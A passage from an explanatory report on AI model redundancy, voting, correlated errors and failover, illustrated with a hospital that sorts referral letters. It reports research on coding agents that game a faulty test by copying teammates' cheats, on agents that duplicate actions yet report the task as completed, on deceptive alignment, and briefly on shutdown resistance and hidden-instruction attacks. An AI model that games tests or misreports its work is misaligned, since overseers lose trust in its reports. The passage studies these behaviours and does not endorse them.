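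The hospital could ask one team to search the text of the letter for phrases and another to use only the patient's age, blood tests and list of medicines. Suppose each program still fails on 3 per cent of letters, but the letters that are hard for one are never hard for the other. The programs then never fail together, whereas they would both fail on 0.09 per cent of letters if their failures were independent. Littlewood concludes in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* that deliberately different designs can in theory fail together less often than independent ones would.

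Whether they do so in practice depends on how different the hard inputs are. Changing the programming language may make little difference if the difficulty lies in the geometry or the medicine. Both of the hospital's programs would fail on a letter that leaves out the key symptom and has no blood tests attached. Deliberate diversity also has a drawback. Airbus used it in the flight control software of the A320, but Boeing decided against it for the 777. Littlewood and colleagues explain that Boeing would have had to restrict communication between its software and system engineers, and that this communication is an important protection against mistakes in the requirements.

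### Versions written by AI

The other obstacle was money, since three versions cost roughly three times as much to write as one. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people have started experimenting with many versions again.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (June 2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI in place of the students. They gave the original specification to five coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write and test code. Using 23 models between them, the agents made 69 attempts in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of these, 48 passed the 200 entry tests and were then run on a million random inputs.

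Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. That excess is smaller than in 1986, but one very bad program makes the AI programs look better than they should in this comparison. It failed 10,469 times, so it often failed alongside others by chance. Among the 17 programs in Rust, there were 419 joint failures, compared with about five expected if failures were independent.

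Most of the overlap came from programs computing the wrong circle. Two of the conditions require the program to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. The two are very different when the points are nearly in a line. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has radius 13. If the given radius is 6, a program with this fault wrongly answers that the points don't fit.

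Changing the agent or the language did not remove the mistake. Ron and colleagues could compare the failures of 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, and 81 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. They attribute many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. The specification is ambiguous for a smaller group of faults about angles, but the circle condition seems clear enough, and the models got the geometry wrong.

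Ron and colleagues found that voting still helped. Across all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, the average number of failures was 131, compared with 387 for a single program. The worst group failed 419 times, far fewer than the worst program. The published totals are consistent with a pattern in which 18 programs all fail on the same 419 inputs. In that pattern, voting cannot prevent a group with at least two of the 18 from failing on all 419.

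### Voting or choosing a good program

Ron and colleagues call their result the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful, but voting in their experiment served mainly as insurance against picking a bad program. Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. A program picked at random had a 56 per cent chance of being flawless, and a random group of three had a 68 per cent chance of a flawless record. The worst program produced more than half of all failures, and discarding it would have lowered the average to 173 without any voting.

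*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, published in July 2026, covers far more tasks. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 programming-contest problems in five languages and with three styles of prompt. Programs that failed three basic tests were discarded, and votes were simulated among the rest. A program or group counted as reliable on a problem if it passed every test. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five.

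Groups of three programs realised 0.43 of the gain that independent failures would have allowed, and groups of five realised 0.44. When all the programs came from the same model, the figures were only 0.27 and 0.24. Mixing languages helped a little, and mixing prompts hardly at all. The choice of models mattered most. Groups of three drawn from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pair whose failures overlapped least, realised 0.59 of the possible gain.

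Programs that failed on different tests often had the same underlying fault. On one problem about connected values in a grid, 34 partly correct programs showed 16 different patterns of failure. Most of these programs made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged. Failures also overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest permitted ones, where a backup is most likely to be needed.

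No combination of models beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which reached 0.98 alone. Its best combination, with GPT-4.1 mini, reached 0.97. None of the twelve models was among the largest of its time, and the stronger ones overlapped less with other models, so newer models may gain more from being mixed, although they also make fewer mistakes for a vote to correct.

These results favour choosing a good program over voting, if the hospital can tell which program is good. The researchers could tell because they knew the right answer to every test and chose the best program afterwards. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92 per cent chance of passing 200 random tests, as the programs with the circle mistake did. The hospital would need about 7,000 tests with known answers to have a 95 per cent chance of catching such a program. For its rule program, each test would be a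 letter that specialists have already sorted.

If it can't afford that many, it still has good reason to run several programs, even though they won't fail independently. On average, voting reduced failures in all three experiments. The programs can also check each other on new letters that no specialist has sorted, and pass any they disagree on to a doctor.

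## Whether different AI models can back each other up

The hospital could also rent a second model from another developer. It could keep that model on standby for when the first is down, or send every letter to both models and compare the levels they choose.

Shared mistakes matter little when the second model is only a standby. If both models would put the patient with the aching jaw in the twelve-month queue, that patient is no worse off during an outage of the first model, and the second model sorts the letters that would otherwise pile up. The second model only has to be good enough on its own and keep running when the first one stops, which it may not do if both run in the same data centre. When the hospital compares the models' answers, however, the second model's usefulness depends on how much their mistakes overlap, because it can expose or outvote only the errors it doesn't make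 itself.

### Asking again or asking another model

A vote among repeated answers from one model, like a vote among identical copies, removes only random errors. Adding a different model may also correct mistakes that the first one makes every time.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, used hard multiple-choice questions to compare a group of repeated answers from the best model with a group of answers from different models of broadly similar accuracy. Errors had a correlation of 0.80 in the repeated answers and 0.42 in the mixed group. (A correlation of 0 means that an error in one answer makes an error in the other no more likely, and 1 means that the two are always wrong together.) With three answers in each group, the mixed group scored 2.7 percentage points higher on average. Its 2.0-point lead in competition mathematics was not statistically significant.

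The mixed team won only because its members were about equally good. When members differ in ability, two weak models can outvote a strong one. Chen formed all 455 possible trios from 15 models of unequal ability, and on the hard questions the majority vote scored on average ten points below the trio's best member.

### How often models share mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often different models choose the same wrong answer, using data from two public leaderboards. On the first, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. On the second, which had 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

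The danger for the hospital is that both models give the same wrong answer, because the second then appears to confirm the first and no doctor sees the letter.

More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even when they came from different developers. Goel and colleagues reached the same conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), using a measure that adjusts for accuracy. Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of this, since two models that both give the correct answer are then counted as sharing an error. Still, the pattern is a problem for a hospital that wants two excellent models to check each other, because one is more likely to miss the other's mistakes.

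Products with different brands may run on the same model. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. A customer who paid for both to catch errors would have gained almost nothing.

### Nine models and about two votes

Researchers often use a panel of models to grade other models' output, expecting models from different developers to correct each other's mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested such a panel. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The study counted the majority answer from 100 human readers as correct.

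Kohli used a formula from survey statistics to work out how many independent votes the panel was worth. Score each model 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right, and suppose that these scores all have variance v. The average score of k independent models has variance v/k, so a larger panel gives a steadier result. If each pair of models has correlation φ, the variance of the average is larger:

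(v/k) × (1 + (k − 1)φ).

A panel of n independent models would have variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes,

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The nine models in Kohli's panel had an average correlation (φ) of 0.391, which made them equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Five models with the same correlation would be equivalent to 1.95. At this correlation, no panel of any size could exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6 votes.

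The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0 per cent of the pairs and its best member on 71.8 per cent, a difference too small to be meaningful. On two other sets of sentences, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. The panel beat its average member, which was right on about 67.5 per cent of the first set. As with separately written programs, voting protects a user who can't tell which member is best.

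All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Even when the models were unanimous, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among nine independent opinions would be. The hospital can still use unanimity to hold fewer letters for a doctor, since accuracy fell to 63 per cent when any model disagreed.

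Kohli tried to make the models less alike by changing how they answered. Rewording the prompt and adding more randomness barely changed the effective number of votes, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered the number to 1.94. Ambiguity in some of the sentence pairs explains only part of the result, because the panel was still worth just 2.67 votes on pairs where at least 80 per cent of the human readers agreed.

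The limit also applies to more sophisticated ways of combining answers than a simple majority vote. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) models yes-or-no questions with a hidden difficulty that affects every AI model. If each AI model is right 90 per cent of the time and this shared difficulty accounts for 40 per cent of the variation in their performance, the paper's formula gives an error rate of 2.1 per cent, even with an unlimited number of AI models and the best possible way of combining their answers.

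### Another developer or a better model

Mixing developers made little difference in Kohli's panel. Two models from the same family had only slightly more similar errors than two from different families, and the three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most similar, with a correlation of 0.60. A panel of the best model from each of the seven families was worth 1.93 votes, fewer than the full nine-model panel.

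Even when mixing families does lower the correlation, it may not prevent many shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judge whether a claim is true. If the models wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation φ, both accept it with probability

p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

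Suppose two models each accept 20 per cent of false claims, and the correlation between their errors, φ, is 0.36. Together they then miss 9.8 per cent of false claims, because both models accept them. Lowering φ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2 per cent. Keeping φ at 0.36 and lowering each model's error rate to 15 per cent reduces it further, to 6.8 per cent.

Gorbett and colleagues found this drop in correlation, from 0.36 to 0.26, when they paired open-weight models from different families. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent with one method of reading the models' verdicts, and rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent with another. Both methods took the verdicts from the models' internal calculations, so the figures may differ for written answers. Still, the formula applies to any two models and suggests that the hospital should look first for an accurate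 second model and only then for an unusual one.

### When every model is wrong

The all-wrong rate is the share of inputs on which every model in a pool is wrong. It limits the accuracy of any method that picks one of the models' answers, such as a vote or a router (a program that selects which model should answer each input). If all the models are wrong on 5 per cent of inputs, no such method can be right on more than 95 per cent.

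The ceiling doesn't apply to a method that can produce an answer none of the models gave. If one model chooses the most urgent level and another chooses the third most urgent, a program that takes the level between them may be right even though both models are wrong.

Chen measured how often 67 models from 21 providers, including the strongest available in June 2026, all failed on the same problem. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly lie between 3.0 and 8.1 per cent. Some of the 17 may be grading errors. Chen warns that the automatic grading was sensitive to how models presented their answers, and the best model's score of 83.6 per cent is low for such problems in 2026.

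Taken at face value, these figures put the ceiling at 94.8 per cent, 11.2 points above the best model. Reaching it would require knowing which model is right about each problem. Chen tried four routers on a smaller pool with 4.4 points to gain. The most successful gained about a tenth of that, which could have been due to chance. Another router, a language model, sent every question to the model with the best overall record.

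Correlations between pairs of models don't determine the all-wrong rate. Suppose the hospital can choose between two pools of three models and tests each pool on 100 letters. In both pools, every model is wrong on 20 letters and every pair is wrong together on ten. The correlation is therefore 0.375 for every pair, and each pool is worth 1.7 votes. Yet the two pools can differ greatly in how often all three models are wrong together. In the table, models that are wrong about the same letter are assumed to choose the same wrong level.

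| | Pool A | Pool B |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 60 letters | 70 letters |
| One wrong | 30 | 0 |
| Two wrong | 0 | 30 |
| All three wrong | 10 | 0 |
| Majority vote right | 90 | 70 |
| Models disagree | 30 | 30 |
| Wrong with no disagreement | 10 | 0 |

Pool A has an all-wrong rate of 10 per cent and Pool B of zero, but Pool A is better for voting. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, gives the rule for three models. If D is the average share of inputs on which a pair is wrong together and F is the all-wrong rate, the vote is right on a share of

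1 − 3D + 2F.

The vote fails on a letter when at least two of the three models are wrong. Adding up the shared errors for the three pairs of models counts each letter that all three models got wrong three times, so the formula subtracts two of those counts. With D fixed at 0.1, a higher F means that the shared errors fall on fewer letters.

If the hospital sends every disagreement to a doctor, Pool B is better. The doctor reads 30 letters with either pool, but ten wrong levels go undetected with Pool A and none with Pool B. The hospital therefore has to decide how it will use the answers before it chooses the models. It also has to test the whole pool on letters with known answers, because a table of pairwise correlations would show no difference between the two pools.

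In Chen's mathematics test, a standard statistical model that used only pairwise correlations predicted that all the AI models would be wrong on 2.1 per cent of problems, less than half the measured rate. The gap grew with the size of the pool. Chen attributes it to problems that are too hard for all the models, much as Eckhardt and Lee explained joint failures by inputs that are hard for every programming team.

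How often every model is wrong also depends on the question format. On 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models was always right. When Chen had models answer a set of 79 such questions without the options, all the models got the same ten wrong. With options to choose from, a few models in a large pool will be right by luck. The hospital's task is also multiple-choice, since models choose among five levels. If 52 models each picked a level at random, the chance that all would be wrong is about one in 100,000. A low all-wrong rate in a large pool may therefore reflect lucky guesses, which no router can identify.

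### Choosing models that fail differently

Turkmen and colleagues prove that if models made independent errors, the best team would consist of the most accurate ones. Because models' errors overlap, the researchers build a team one model at a time, adding whichever gives the most new information about the right answer. This method beat picking the most accurate models on medical exam questions, general knowledge and film reviews. It needs a set of questions with known answers, which for the hospital would be letters that specialists have already sorted.

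Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, found a way to choose models without such a set. They collected 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and ran them through a file-compression program. Compression saves space on repeated patterns, so two texts with a similar structure take up less space when compressed together than separately. They then repeated the comparison with the characters shuffled, to correct for the length of the answers and the characters they contained. What remains after this correction measures how differently two models put their text together.

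In one study, researchers scored all 501,942 possible teams of five models and selected the 200 most diverse. On ten sets of test questions, majority votes in these teams gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other teams of equally capable models, a reduction of about one in ten. The diverse teams also gave more correct answers, 72.4 per 100 compared with 71.6. Choosing models whose answers differed in meaning removed fewer wrong answers.

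The gain depended on the voting rule. When at least four of the five models had to agree, the diverse teams answered fewer questions and were no more accurate on the ones they answered. At the hospital, more letters would go to the doctor, and the error rate among the rest would be no lower.

Kim's audit of five older diversity measures gives reason to be careful with any diversity score. A pool can look diverse because its members are weak, since models that are often wrong have more chances to disagree. One measure tracked the models' average error rate almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.97 to 0.99). Once the accuracy of each model in a three-model team was known, none of the five measures added much to predictions of how well the team's vote would do.

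The measure from Tieman and Markou was not among the five, but their comparison avoids the main pitfall because they matched the teams for ability. However, they compared teams only with other teams. Kim compared the vote of each three-model team with the team's best member. The vote beat the best member in 9.95 per cent of teams on a broad knowledge test, 4.68 per cent on questions about common misconceptions and 0.61 per cent on questions that required combining several documents. When Kim picked the best member using half the questions and tested it on the rest, as a real user would have to, these shares rose to 16, 13 and 3 per cent.

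A team of models chosen for diversity therefore makes fewer mistakes than a similar team chosen without regard to it, but usually does worse than its best member alone. If the hospital has enough sorted letters to identify that member, it should let that model choose the level and use the others to flag letters for a doctor.

### When models see each other's work

Models can also lose their independence after the hospital has chosen them, if one model's output becomes part of another's input. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how cheating spreads among coding agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The rules forbade tailoring code to the test, so an honest agent had to fail the test or report it. Agents working alone broke the rule in 7 per cent of cases.

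Vaid then put copies of the same model into teams with a shared record of everyone's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 per cent of agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests.

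Rejecting cheats did not stop other agents from copying them. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. A warning from an honest agent worked better if it came early. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the record didn't say whether the earlier cheat had passed, and 82 per cent cheated when the record showed it as accepted. Vaid suggests that agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission, learn from it a method that works, or both.

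A mixed team might stop cheating from spreading if one member resists it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, while every OpenAI model in the study cheated more after seeing one. But a model's developer doesn't reliably predict its resistance either. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

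Vaid tested only programming problems, and sorting a letter offers no obvious way to cheat. The hospital would still be wise to have each model choose a level before it sees another's choice, and to start a fresh conversation for every letter. In Vaid's experiments, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent.

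### Safety methods with the same weaknesses

Models can also fail together because their developers used similar safety methods. Developers increasingly combine several such methods so that one can fail without causing harm, which engineers call defence in depth. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask whether the methods would fail under the same conditions. Ten methods that each fail a tenth of the time would all fail at once in one case in ten billion if their failures were independent, but in one case in ten if they always failed together.

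Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques, methods for making AI systems behave as people intend, against seven conditions that might make them fail. In the most common technique, people rate a model's answers and training favours the answers they prefer. In a second, another model gives the ratings, and in a third, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. Dung and Mai judge that the same five conditions could make all three fail. For example, a model might learn early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' aims. Judging an answer might also be almost as hard as producing it, which would make the ratings unreliable.

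Two other techniques complement each other better. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. The only definite weakness they share in Dung and Mai's table is that good behaviour learned in training may not carry over to new situations. This weakness affects six of the seven techniques. The exception is a proposed system that would explain and predict without acting in the world, but it would probably be less capable than ordinary models, so companies would have less reason to build it.

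The analysis is exploratory, and Dung and Mai did not measure failure rates. Two techniques that the same condition could defeat may still fail in different cases, just as two models that struggle with the same letters do not always misread them at the same time. The table and the text are also inconsistent about iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems. The table lists it as safe from deception and from collusion between systems, but the text says it may be prone to both.

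Rival AI developers use some of the same training techniques, which can make a second model less reliable as a backup. Training on human ratings is standard across the industry, so two models from different developers may behave badly under the same unusual conditions, even if they make different mistakes on ordinary letters.

Dung and Mai also suggest keeping some techniques in reserve, for instance in case models begin to resist shutdown. This would be a very cold standby, because a developer would first have to train a new model with the reserve technique.

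## Detecting a failure and switching to the backup

A backup helps only if something notices that the main system has failed and hands its work over correctly. Engineers call this handover failover. Suppose the hospital's main model stops answering at nine on Monday morning, and a model from another developer is on standby. The failover then has six steps:

1. **Notice.** The booking software sends a letter and gets no answer within its limit of 30 seconds.
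2. **Decide.** One slow answer is a poor reason to switch, so the software waits until three letters in a row have failed.
3. **Stop the old component.** The main model may only be slow. If it keeps working after the backup starts, both may book an appointment for the same patient, so the software first blocks the main model's access to the booking system.
4. **Transfer the state.** The backup needs the queue of unsorted letters and a record of the finished ones.
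5. **Start the backup.** A hot standby can begin at once, while a cold one has to load first.
6. **Return.** When the main model answers again, the software tries it on a few letters before sending it the rest. Otherwise an unstable service could make the work bounce back and forth all morning.

### What a missed failure costs

Coverage, c, is the probability that the system detects a failure and the backup takes over correctly, given that a failure has occurred. If the main system and the backup each work with probability r, and fail independently, the pair works with probability

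r + c(1 − r)r.

The main system and the backup each work with probability r, and the switch to the backup succeeds with probability c. If the main system fails, the switch must succeed and the backup must work. With r = 0.99, the pair works with probability 0.9999 when c = 1 and 0.9989 when c = 0.9, so it fails about eleven times as often with the less reliable switch.

Improving the backup would help much less than raising c. A backup that never failed would raise 0.9989 only to 0.9990, whereas raising c to 0.99 would give 0.9998. Missing a tenth of the failures is about as harmful as having a tenth of them also disable the backup, which is the case of β = 0.1 calculated earlier.

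Coverage depends heavily on the kind of failure. Suppose the model fails on one letter in a hundred, half the time by not answering and half by choosing a wrong level. A time limit catches 99 per cent of the missing answers, but the hospital's checks catch only 20 per cent of the wrong levels. Coverage is then about 0.6, and the pair fails on 0.41 per cent of letters. Nearly all of these failures are wrong levels that the checks missed, so a faster switch or a third model on standby would make almost no difference.

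### Ways to notice a failure

| Method | At the hospital | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit | The software stops waiting after 30 seconds | Missing and late answers | Wrong levels |
| Health check | A small program asks every minute whether the service is running | Outages, even when no letters are arriving | Wrong levels |
| Known-answer probe | The software sends old letters that specialists have already sorted | Bad updates and other widespread faults | Rare faults and single misreadings |
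| Output check | Fixed rules test every answer | Impossible or implausible levels | Plausible wrong levels |
| Second model | Another model sorts the same letter | Mistakes that only one model makes | Shared mistakes |

Time limits and health checks use few resources and work well for omission failures. The main difficulty is choosing the time limit. If it is too short, the software discards good answers that arrive late, and it may switch to the backup when the system is busy but working normally.

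Detecting a fault that affects few requests takes many probes. If a fault strikes 0.8 per cent of requests at random, a set of 20 probes has only a 15 per cent chance of including an affected request. The hospital would need about 370 probes to raise that chance to 95 per cent, and it would still detect the fault only if the fault changed the level on an affected letter.

The last two methods can produce false alarms, which the coverage formula leaves out. When a rule or a second model rejects a correct level, the case goes to the backup or a doctor. Stricter checks raise coverage but also send more work to a backup that may be less accurate.

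### Six weeks of worse answers

The figure of 0.8 per cent comes from Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025. It explains how three bugs made some Claude models give worse answers for weeks while the service kept running.

The first bug appeared on 5 August, when Anthropic's software began sending 0.8 per cent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing increased that share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour. Because the routing was "sticky", a user's later messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got one bad answer after another while others noticed nothing.

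Changes in late August introduced the other two bugs, which affected Google's TPUs, one of three kinds of chip that run Claude. The first bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The second came from a compiler, a program that translates the model's code into instructions for the chip, and could remove the most probable next word from consideration.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. Its own tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. Anthropic's public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the problem as resolved on 17 September, 43 days after the first bug appeared.

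Running on several kinds of chip kept the two TPU bugs from affecting customers who used Claude through other companies' cloud platforms. But it also made the symptoms differ from platform to platform, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. The compiler bug was especially hard to diagnose because it came and went depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on.

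Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive tests and promising to run them continuously on the systems that serve users. A hospital would still want to send its own test requests through the same account and connection as its real letters. With sticky routing, test requests sent another way could all reach a healthy server while the letters went to a faulty one.

### Recovery blocks

A probe can show that a model has become worse in general. A recovery block, which Brian Randell introduced in 1975, checks each result and runs an alternative program if the result fails the check. *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (Randell, 1978), a later reprint, gives the aim as coping with errors from remaining design faults and not merely with occasional hardware malfunctions.

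A recovery block saves the program's state and runs the primary version of the code. An acceptance test then checks the result. If the result fails the test, or the version crashes or takes too long, the block restores the saved state and runs the next version. If every version fails, the block reports an error to the program that contains it.

The hospital could try its main model first, then the second model and finally the program with fixed rules, leaving the letter for a doctor if all three fail. The acceptance test might require the answer to be one of the five levels and reject "within a year" for any letter that mentions sudden loss of vision. Unlike voting, this method normally requires running only one model.

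An acceptance test usually checks less than full correctness. In *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques*, Melliar-Smith (1983) gives the example of a program that sorts numbers. The test checks that the output is in order and has the same sum as the input, which takes less computation than checking that every number is still there. A faulty program that turned 3, 1, 2 into 1, 1, 4 would pass.

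Melliar-Smith also calculated how much such a test matters. If a version makes an error with a small probability f, and the test misses an error with probability g, a wrong result gets through with a probability of about g × f. This holds however many versions the block has, because extra versions help only after the test has rejected a result.

This calculation assumes that the versions and the test fail independently. If a mistaken specification misleads everyone who wrote the versions and the test, the wrong result passes the test. Melliar-Smith expected many of the faults left in thoroughly tested flight software to be shared in this way, and concluded that recovery blocks alone would not make the software reliable enough.

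### Actions that the software cannot undo

Restoring a saved state works for a program's own memory, but Johnson points out in *Software Design Techniques* that it gets complicated when the failed module has already affected the equipment it controls. Programs that exchange data pose another problem. If one returns to an earlier state, its partner may have to do the same, which can force the first back even further. Randell and Xu (2025) recall in *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations* that a 1975 paper named this the domino effect. A single error can leave all the programs without a usable state to return to.

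AI agents that act on other systems have the same problem. Suppose the hospital lets an agent book appointments, and the booking system doesn't reply in time. The request may have been lost, may have succeeded without the reply getting through, or may still be on its way. A backup that takes over and resends the request may book the patient twice.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) reports 25,930 tests of nine models on simulated services such as billing and email. When only the reply was lost, the strongest models looked up whether the action had happened and duplicated it in 0.5 per cent of runs. When the request was still on its way, the lookup found nothing, and the same models duplicated the action in 56 per cent of runs. Li proves that checking cannot prevent these duplicates unless there is a known limit on how long a request can remain in transit. The agents rarely reported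 the duplicates, and in 90 per cent of the runs with one, they described the task as completed.

A service can prevent duplicates by accepting idempotency keys, which are unique labels attached to requests. If two requests carry the same key, the service acts once and returns the original result for the second. In Li's tests, duplicates fell from 28 to 4 per cent when every service accepted keys. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key out of the first request or changed it when they retried.

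Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied naturally occurring failures in code written by agents. They estimate that when code had failed after completing some of its actions, the agent's recovery did lasting harm in about a quarter of cases. Two thirds of the harmful recoveries repeated an action, which an idempotency key can prevent by letting the receiving system recognize the repeat. The rest deleted a user's data or did something new and wrong, such as ordering the wrong product, and a key can't prevent either of these. In a pilot with 17 cases and one model, keys chosen by the model didn't noticeably reduce harm, because the model generated a new key for the same action.

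Neither study measured the effect of switching models halfway through a task, but a replacement model is unlikely to use the right key if it doesn't receive it. The hospital's software should therefore create the key, for instance from the referral number and the type of action, and store it outside both models. The software also needs a rule that allows legitimate repeats, such as a second appointment after a cancellation.

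### When a different model takes over

A backup model also has to continue from where the failed model stopped. *ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes a voice assistant whose provider failed for eleven seconds. A second provider took over and every health check looked normal, but the new model had received none of the earlier conversation, so the user had to start again.

Pandey and Singh, who work for a company that sells software for switching to a backup model, tested 750 failovers between two older models. The backup recalled a fact from the start of the conversation in 744 cases when it received the full history, and in none when it received only the last message. The second result was almost inevitable, and many existing gateways already forward the complete request. More worryingly, when 100 conversations ran at once, an early version of the test software mixed up their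 histories, which it kept in shared memory, and correct recall fell to about 28 per cent. In a hospital, such a bug could add one patient's symptoms to another patient's letter.

Even when a backup model receives the complete conversation history, its answers can be affected by what the previous model wrote. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had one model write all but the last answer in a conversation and another write the last. On a test of following instructions, the switch changed the second model's success rate by between −8 and +13 percentage points, compared with conversations it had written alone. Models tended to continue the format their predecessor had used. On questions about a text, they sometimes stuck to the predecessor's answers even though they still had the text. Khraishi and colleagues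 recommend replaying old conversations through a backup before relying on it, and recording which model wrote each answer.

How much of the record of earlier work to pass to the backup model depends on which model is stronger. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) tested switching models partway through real programming tasks, pairing a weaker and a stronger model from each of two families, Claude and GPT. The second model always received the files the first had edited, but not always the record of the earlier work. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

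| | Claude, weaker to stronger | GPT, weaker to stronger | Claude, stronger to weaker | GPT, stronger to weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model alone | 60.7 | 58.7 | 54.6 | 63.6 |
| Stronger model alone | 79.2 | 83.7 | 75.8 | 85.8 |
| Switch with full record | 69.2 | 67.5 | 65.6 | 81.0 |
| Switch with files only | 72.4 | 79.7 | 60.9 | 75.4 |

A backup weaker than the model it replaced did better when it received the record of that model's work. A stronger backup did better without it, probably because the record contained the weaker model's mistakes. With the Claude models, restarting with the stronger model was cheaper and more successful than continuing from the full record. Backups are often weaker than the models they replace, so they should usually receive the record. These were planned switches within one developer's model family, and switching to another developer's model may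 lose more.

Prompts don't transfer perfectly between models either. In *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026), a prompt tuned for the model that used it raised scores by 3.5 percentage points on average, compared with 1.3 for a prompt tuned for another model. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that borrowed prompts lowered accuracy by 1.4 per cent on average. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), 31 of 49 transfers helped and 16 hurt. The average loss is small, but some transfers fail completely. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), prompts with shortened examples usually worked on other models, but one failed on all five it was tried on. The hospital should therefore write and test a separate prompt for its backup.

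Providers also use different formats for instructions and for tool calls, the structured messages a model uses to operate other software. A gateway can translate between these formats, but a small translation error may cause the booking system to reject every appointment the backup tries to make.

Models also differ in what they refuse to answer. *Beyond Automation* (2025) reports that three of four assistants completed the same harmless request, while the fourth, ChatGPT, broke off. One request is little evidence of how often this happens, but the hospital should still check whether its backup will process letters about overdoses or sexual assault, which a cautious model might refuse.

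The hospital must also repeat its safety tests on the backup. A filter adjusted to catch the main model's typical mistakes may miss the backup's, and the backup may follow a hidden instruction that the main model does not. These tests are even more important because an attacker may be able to force the switch.

### When the backup is too small

A failover sends the full load to the backup at once. If two copies share the work, each must normally use no more than half its capacity so that either can carry everything alone. With three copies, each can use up to two thirds, because two remain if one fails. Renting a second provider's model does not remove the problem, because providers limit how many requests a customer may send per minute.

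Retries can turn a capacity shortage into a complete failure. In one of Pandey and Singh's trials, 100 conversations switched at the same moment to a backup that accepted 15 requests a minute, which rejected most of them. The software waited exactly two seconds before each retry, so the rejected requests all came back together and used up the limit again, a pattern called a retry storm. Retry storms get worse when several layers of software retry separately. If three layers each try a request three times, one request can become 27.

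Longer and partly random waits spread the requests out. Pandey and Singh used a wait of

min(30, 2ᵃ + u) seconds,

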